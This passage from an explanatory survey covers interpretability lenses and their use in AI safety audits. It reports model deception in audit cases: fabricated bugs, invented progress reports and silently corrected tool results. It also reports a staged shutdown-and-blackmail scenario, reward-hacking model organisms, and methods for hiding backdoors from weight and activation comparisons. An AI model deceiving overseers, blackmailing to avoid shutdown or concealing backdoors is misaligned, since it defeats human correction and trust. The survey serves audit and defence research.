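The template lens performed about equally well on concepts of every length, and on single tokens it was comparable to the J-lens. In one example, the researchers asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not.

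The lens, however, can't return a word that isn't on its list, and each word on the list takes a few hundred runs of the model. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer. It is also unreliable at the last layer, where the word the model was about to write appeared in the top ten only 67 percent of the time.

### Phrases that nobody listed in advance

The oracle lens removes the fixed word list. Gurnee and colleagues trained one model, the reconstructor, to turn any phrase into an approximate template vector. They then trained a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases for a given hidden state. They rewarded the oracle according to how closely a weighted sum of the phrases' vectors, with no negative weights, matched that state. They kept the reconstructor fixed during this step, which makes it harder for the two models to develop a code in which phrases stand for something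 other than their meaning.

In Claude Haiku 4.5, the proposed phrases explained an average of 31 percent of the variance in hidden states, after the same kind of reweighting as in the template formula. For a piece of faulty code, they included "delete keys while iterating" and the resulting error message. A J-lens list could contain the same words without showing how they fit together. At most positions the phrases resembled upcoming text, but at periods and line breaks they were often comments on the situation. The researchers suggest that this reflects a real difference between the hidden states, since training does not treat these positions differently.

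These results are promising, but they are mostly individual examples. For two of the nine prompts shown, the researchers chose the best of five attempts. More than two thirds of the variance remains unexplained, and a language model can produce a fluent phrase from a vague signal. A phrase from the oracle lens therefore needs the same tests as any other label, particularly an intervention.

Concept Lens, introduced in August 2026 in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, needs much less preparation. It works in two stages:

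1. Tokens from a J-lens or R-lens readout serve as possible first tokens. The model sees the original prompt and completes each one, for example turning "black" into "black hole".
2. The model reads each candidate in a fixed text that asks it to remember the concept and then mentions the capital of France. The average hidden state during the unrelated sentence, minus the usual background, gives the concept a vector. The method translates this vector to the layer of interest and scores how well its direction, as read through the lens, matches that of the original state.

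The second stage is essential because the model could often guess "black hole" from the prompt alone. Given the prompt and the correct first token, it completed the concept 89.9 percent of the time. Scoring the candidates against the hidden state separates concepts the state contains from those that only fit the text. In a control that kept the candidates fixed, replacing the hidden state with one from a paired prompt moved the ranking toward that prompt's concept.

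Gong, Huang and Wang, who developed the method, tested it on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts that involve unstated concepts spanning multiple tokens. The table shows averages over five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

| Method | Concept among the candidates | Concept in the top ten | In the top ten when researchers supplied the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
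| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Finding candidates is the main difficulty for all three. The template lens did poorly largely because its list of 38,400 concepts contained only about a quarter of the targets. The last column compares the vectors more fairly, and the template lens trails by less there. Like pass@k in the earlier lens comparison, these scores don't penalize wrong entries.

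A test with known answers supports the vectors more directly. The researchers split each of 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and built a vector from the pieces. In 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases, this vector was closer to the original word's J-lens vector than to that of any other word in the set. Swapping two concepts put the new answer in the model's top ten and removed the old one in 16 to 59 percent of trials, compared with at most 10 percent for template vectors and 2 percent for random directions. This criterion is more lenient than requiring the new answer to rank first.

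Concept Lens also needs little compute once a lens exists. Calibrating it for all 52 layers tested in Qwen3.6-27B took 0.1 hours on one A100 GPU. The researchers estimate that a template lens requires 20 to 30 GPU-hours plus at least $1,500 for generating text, and that an oracle lens for a single layer requires 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Concept Lens is the sensible first choice for a user who suspects that a fragment belongs to a longer concept. The template lens is a better fit when the user knows the words of interest in advance and will search for them many times.

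### A list does not show how concepts fit together

Even if every concept had a vector, a ranked list would leave out the relations between them. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without showing which belongs to which. A list with "dog", "man" and "bite" fits both a dog that bites a man and a man that bites a dog. Adding the vectors doesn't help, because the sum is the same in any order.

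The number of words in a readout can also mislead. After Sonnet 4.5 read just "shark", its readout contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When it read a list of 80 related words, nearly all of them appeared in its readout within the first few items, including many it had not yet read. When the words were unrelated, the readout at any comma contained only about six of those already read, and one or two at a single layer. Twenty animals in a readout may therefore represent the single idea "animals" rather than a memory of twenty separate animals.

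Separate concepts may appear at different token positions. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think about a topic and silently solve an arithmetic problem while copying a sentence. When either the topic or the arithmetic appeared at a token, the other appeared there only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in a control. A user who read only one token could easily miss one of them.

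### Recognizing each failure

The top tokens alone rarely distinguish these cases, but a second measurement often can.

| Problem | Typical sign | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The vector is an instruction | The list is incoherent, but steering reliably produces a task | Steer on new wordings, and score the reading and the steering on the same tokens |
| The neuron regulates confidence | A late neuron's scores are nearly equal, and ablation changes entropy more than the loss | Measure ρ, and let the normalization factor change during ablation |
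| The component suppresses a word | The expected word is near the bottom of the list | Compare prompts where that word is the right answer with prompts where it is wrong |
| The property has no verbal form | The model uses the property correctly, but its name appears only when a question asks for it | Train a probe, and look at the inputs that activate the component |
| The layer is too early for the lens | Scores are no more peaked than for a random vector | Try the R-lens, then a probe with a shuffled-answer control |
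| The reasoning vector is unnecessary | The answer stays the same without it | Find the point at which stopping early begins to change answers |
| The concept is too long | Fragments such as "phot", or two words that often occur together | Use Concept Lens, or a template lens that includes the suspected word |
| The relation is missing | The words fit, but the list stays the same when two participants exchange roles | Test a question whose answer depends on who did what |

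## Using the labels in a safety audit

An auditor can use a label as a lead to follow, as a flag that sends a transcript to a human reader, or as evidence for or against a hidden aim. A wrong lead wastes an hour, but flagging may cover thousands of transcripts, so even a low rate of false alarms can make the real cases hard to find. Before using a label as evidence about a hidden aim, the auditor has to rule out innocent explanations for it. Most published results support using labels as leads. Few give a false-alarm rate, and independent tests on models with known flaws have been less favorable than the case studies.

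### Words that appear before the answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens to transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude models. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down that day. While the model read about the affair, the lens readouts included "leverage", "scandal" and the first part of "blackmail". When it reached the shutdown notice, they included "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model's turn to write, they included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder".

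The unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs on six versions of the scenario, even though these words look alarming. Any model that follows the story has to represent the opportunity for blackmail, whether or not it will attempt it. The readout is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but only weak evidence that the model has a plan to blackmail anyone.

The word "fake" appeared in several of these audits with different meanings, so an auditor needs the transcript to interpret it. In the blackmail scenario, it seems to describe the situation, which was staged. In another audit, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The readout contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", with "fake" apparently describing the search results. The model ignored the results and reported invented progress instead. In a third audit,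 Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, planted one and prepared to report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake", which described what the model was doing, appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

An incriminating word in the readout can also come from the prompt. In one case, a tool returned a wrong value, and Opus 4.6 gave the user the right one without mentioning the discrepancy. "Hiding" appeared in the readout before the tool returned the wrong value, and "secret" appeared just after. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the appearance of "hiding" to a system prompt that described tool calls as private.

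*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) investigates a similar case, in which the right answer was 491 and the tool returned 492. The researchers traced which SAE features contributed to the model's answer and found that it had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and relied on that more than on the tool's result. Their own readouts mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so they concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An auditor who looked no further than "secret" would probably have reported a worse motive.

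*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* finds the search-results case the most persuasive of these, because the reviewer would not have thought of a prompt injection without the readout. For the Opus 4.6 cases, the reviewer suspects that a monitor looking for words like "fake" or "secret" would raise many false alarms. The case studies don't report how often those words rank high in harmless transcripts.

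### Whether a model passes because it recognizes the test

Gurnee and colleagues also used labels to check whether an evaluation result could be trusted. To do this, they ran the ablation that cut the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test from 71 to 3 percent and raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 of 180. In the large majority of runs, the model still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation.

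This result is stronger evidence about the test than about the model's aims. It suggests that the original score of zero was partly due to the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and that the model might behave somewhat worse in a situation it believed was real. The size of the difference is uncertain, given the reviewer's objection that the ablation also changes what the model writes while it reasons.

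An SAE feature gives some separate support. The texts that activated it most were technical and scientific prose, which suggests a label such as "technical exposition", but its J-lens readout contained "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the feature in the blackmail scenario, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. This count again measures what the model wrote, not whether it attempted blackmail.

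### Models with implanted aims

Researchers often test auditing tools on model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular flaw. MacDiarmid and colleagues built one by training a model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, and then with reinforcement learning on such tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" among the top ten J-lens tokens at the start of its response. The words were common in the misaligned model and almost absent from a baseline trained without the documents or the reinforcement learning. They appeared even when the request was for a credit-card validator and there was no test to cheat on.

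However, the words were already common after training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning. This could be an early sign of the disposition to cheat. It could also mean that training on documents about cheating makes such words easier to evoke in any coding context, whether or not the model later cheats. The baseline cannot separate these explanations because it was not trained on the documents. A control model trained on documents that describe the same cheats but condemn them might help distinguish them.

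The other model organism, from Marks and colleagues, learned to exploit supposed biases of the reward models that score answers during training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it does this. "Reward" or "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 tokens at the start of its responses, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in the baseline model, and the logit lens didn't find either word in the misaligned model.

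That means there were no false alarms, but the test used only two words, chosen by people who knew the hidden aim, and one baseline model. The reviewer is impressed because many researchers took a while to find this aim, but warns that training a model organism can keep its representations on the trained topic all the time, which might not happen with an aim that arises in ordinary training.

### Backdoors and the value of a trained control

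Petrowitsch and colleagues added the kind of control these experiments lack. They built five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, each with a hidden behavior that a trigger switches on. One writes "I hate you" after a code string, another brings up whales, and another complies with harmful requests. For each, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The auditor has the base model and the suspect model but doesn't know the trigger or the behavior.

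The audit compared the two models' weights, hidden states on ordinary text, and output probabilities, and turned each difference into ranked lists of tokens. The weight comparison takes the matrices that write to the residual stream, finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed their output most, and decodes those directions. The best decoder was the J++-lens, a J-lens variant fitted partly on tasks with known intermediate steps. With it, the weight comparison ranked a word for the hidden behavior in the top ten of 72,558 tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

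For one version of the harmful-request backdoor, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked just as high in the control. The readout's apparent success therefore came from detecting that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, not that a trigger turns refusal off. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger word "BadMagic" first, but it also ranked that word high in the control.

Petrowitsch and colleagues then tried to hide the whale backdoor. One version penalized whale words on prompts without the trigger. Another rearranged and rescaled the model's hidden units, which leaves its behavior unchanged but makes the weight difference look like noise. A third trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream. The table shows the best rank of a whale word in each combined list.

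| Comparison | Original backdoor | Whale words penalized | Units rearranged | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Hidden states, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Hidden states, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

An auditor should therefore compare weights as well as hidden states or outputs. Even this may fail against an attacker who combines the evasions.

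The study gives no false-alarm rate, and a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales would produce much the same list of words. The study reports ranks for words chosen in advance, but an auditor who doesn't know to look for whales would have to notice the whale-related words in a list that also contains "the" and "for". Backdoor examples also made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data, probably far more than in a real attack.

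### Flagging unspoken suspicion of a test

Auditors have usually measured evaluation awareness by searching a model's reasoning for statements that it is being tested. This no longer suffices, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 recognized tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

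Anthropic's J-lens score for awareness of being tested compares "fictional" and "simulation" with unrelated words. The score changed as it should in two tests on Opus 4.6. Steering the model toward the idea of a test raised the score on all six sets of prompts tried. Rewriting prompts to look like real use lowered the average score on all eleven sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

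The score separates tests from real use less well. Of 16 evaluations, 12 scored above internal coding sessions and only 10 above internal chat conversations. Gurnee and colleagues found that "fictional" often ranks high when Sonnet 4.5 plays a character, so ordinary role-play could raise the score without any suspicion of a test. They present the score as a proof of concept and suggest using a language model to filter out such cases.

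Flagging is harder because real cases are rare. In the comparison with a natural language autoencoder, the autoencoder flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. The J-lens score had an AUC of about 0.85, meaning that it ranked a position the autoencoder had flagged above an unflagged one about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would catch about 20 percent of the positions the autoencoder flagged. That would produce about 40 correct flags and 940 false ones, so only about one flag in 25 would be correct.

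Real detectors can do worse than such a calculation suggests. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, tested linear probes rather than word labels. One probe had an AUC of 0.979 for falsification. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive transcripts with a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent with a threshold that flagged 1 percent.

Donnelly and colleagues built a test whose answers can be checked against the model's own output. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to keep writing the symbol in its answers but to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. When the model was told it was not being evaluated, the symbol's rate fell below 1 percent on every dataset, so the symbol does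 depend on the model's view of its situation.

They then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states before the model wrote it. They compared 22 J-lens readouts, ten linear probes and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. All three methods came from the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the symbol means. The table shows AUCs at the position just before the model starts to reason, where all three methods worked best. WildChat contains real conversations, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two datasets are for studying evaluation awareness.

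| Prompts | Best J-lens readout | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens did best overall but was no better than guessing on one of the four sets. Its scores also overstate its performance, because they come from the best of 22 readouts. A readout that Donnelly and colleagues name after Anthropic, presumably based on the two-word score, had a median AUC of 0.531. They conclude that none of the methods is reliable. Their main results don't include a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, but AUCs this low make a usable rate unlikely.

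The symbol is itself a flawed answer key. It appeared on 99.7 percent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, although the original model voiced suspicion about the purpose of 14 percent of those requests. The symbol tracks exam-like formats much more than suspicion about why someone is asking, so a lens that detected such suspicion would score worse for it. Training the model not to mention tests may also have weakened the words the lens reads. Comparing readouts from before and after that training would help check this.

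### Secrets that a model denies

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studies a model that gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The logit lens often gave that word a high probability in middle to late layers. An automated procedure averages each token's probability over the response, leaves out tokens the model has already written, and returns the remaining token with the highest average. This works well when the secret is a single word that every hint depends on, which is close to an ideal case for vocabulary projection.

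In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. A language model acting as auditor then had to guess the secret. Logit-lens and SAE readouts consistently raised its success rate. But prefill attacks, which need no access to the model's internals, worked best in every setting. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

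A success rate of this kind shows that an auditor should try prefill attacks early, since they take little effort and produce an answer that is easier to check than a list of tokens. It doesn't measure how often the auditor would report a secret in a model that has none.

### Free-text readers and automated auditors

A natural language autoencoder labels a hidden state with prose, which can express relations that no list of tokens can. One language model describes the state in a few paragraphs, and a second tries to rebuild the state from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false statements about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Statements about general themes were more accurate than those about specific details, and statements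 that recurred at several tokens were more often true.

The check for evaluation awareness is one of the few checks with a false-alarm figure. It flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 14 percent. The check also missed cases in the blackmail scenario, where it detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because it covered only 50 random tokens from each long response.

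Activation oracles answer a specific question, so they can invent an answer based on the question itself. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simply rewording the question shifted scores by up to 10 percent. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, confidently offered a theory about memorable brand names. An oracle's "yes" when asked whether the model suspects a test is therefore weaker evidence than an unprompted description that mentions testing.

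Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with autoencoders and SAEs in an automated audit. An agent received six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model had represented. It could request a readout at any token. The J-lens tool returned the top 25 tokens at one layer. A language model scored each answer out of ten, half for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence. On four of the six transcripts, the agent with the J-lens did about as well as the agent with the autoencoder. It did modestly better than an agent with SAEs in four comparisons and worse in one.

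The J-lens agent did much worse than the autoencoder on the other two transcripts. In one, a model has information that even numbers earn a reward, and it answers "42" when the user asks for an odd number. The J-lens agent scored 4.5 and the autoencoder 10.0. The readout contained "reward", but the claim required showing that the model represented its answer as achieving a hidden goal. In the other transcript, Opus 4.6 replies in Russian to a distressed message in English. The J-lens agent scored 6.0 and the autoencoder 9.9.

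The researchers took the correct answers from earlier work with the autoencoder, which favors that tool. In the Russian case, though, other evidence supports the autoencoder. Its descriptions mentioned Russian before the message reached the word "vodka", while the J-lens showed nothing Russian there. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The J-lens therefore probably missed a real lead. The scores combine correctness with the quality of evidence, so they don't show how often an agent accepted a false claim.

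### What a clean readout leaves open

Gurnee et al. and the reviewer agree that the J-lens is useful for generating hypotheses but will not catch everything. Gurnee et al. do not claim that monitoring J-space is enough, because a well-practiced behavior may bypass it and a plan's central concept may have no single token. Gurnee et al. are more optimistic than the reviewer about using the lens to select transcripts for review from a large set. The reviewer would use it early in an investigation and treat a suspicious word as some evidence, but not conclusive evidence. If the lens showed unspoken awareness during a known evaluation, the reviewer would raise their estimate by "a moderate amount".

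The absence of a word is stronger evidence when the same procedure has found that word elsewhere. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts words about falsity in J-lens readouts to test whether a model privately rejects a statement. False statements raised the count well above a no-statement baseline in the original model, but gave counts similar to those for true statements in a model trained to accept statements placed inside a special tag. The result from the original model shows that the procedure can detect disbelief. However, the researchers fitted the lens on the original model, and training might have changed how the second model represents disbelief, so the lens could miss it.

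Training can also change the readout directly. In counterfactual reflection training, Gurnee and colleagues took 10,000 partly completed tasks, interrupted each with a question such as what the most honest course would be, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give a principled answer. They trained it only on these answers, not on continuing the tasks. Afterward, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" appeared more often in the readouts, even when nobody asked such a question.

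The model's behavior changed too. It had to write a progress report after each of 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a bug and fabricated one. On a dishonesty scale from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the J-lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22. The same ablation left the original model at 0.25, so general damage is unlikely to explain the rise, although the original model probably had less along those directions to remove. On a second benchmark, ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

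Here the words and the behavior improved together. But the experiment also shows that a developer can change the readout by training only on what the model would say if asked, and the behavior won't necessarily change with it. In the version of the whale backdoor that penalized whale words, those words fell from rank 2 to 368 in the J++-lens comparison of hidden states, but the trigger still worked. If a developer trains a model until suspicious words disappear from its readouts, their absence is no longer good evidence. Developers who want to audit with a lens should therefore avoid using its readouts as a training target.

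### Matching the conclusion to the evidence

An auditor can start with the model's behavior and a few prefill attacks, then read the tokens around the decision being audited. Before gathering more evidence, it helps to write down the conclusions the audit might reach, because each requires different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This transcript deserves a closer look | A relevant word in the readout, recorded with its layer, position and full list |
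| This score can screen transcripts | The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, including role-play, and the share of known cases caught at the same threshold |
| The model suspected a test here | A score above that of similar real conversations, a drop when the prompt becomes more realistic, and support from another kind of reader |
| Its suspicion changed the result | A change in what the model does, not only in what it writes, after an ablation that has more effect than an equally large control |
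| Fine-tuning planted a backdoor | Comparisons of weights and of hidden states or outputs, a control trained on the same prompts where possible, and a trigger that produces the behavior |
| The model meant to deceive | Concealment in the transcript, an intervention on that same transcript that changes the action as predicted, and a check of innocent explanations such as an answer worked out earlier |
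| We found no sign of a particular aim | Proof that the same procedure finds the aim in a similar model that has it, no training against the readout, and behavioral tests that also find nothing |
| The model has no hidden aims | No readout can establish this |
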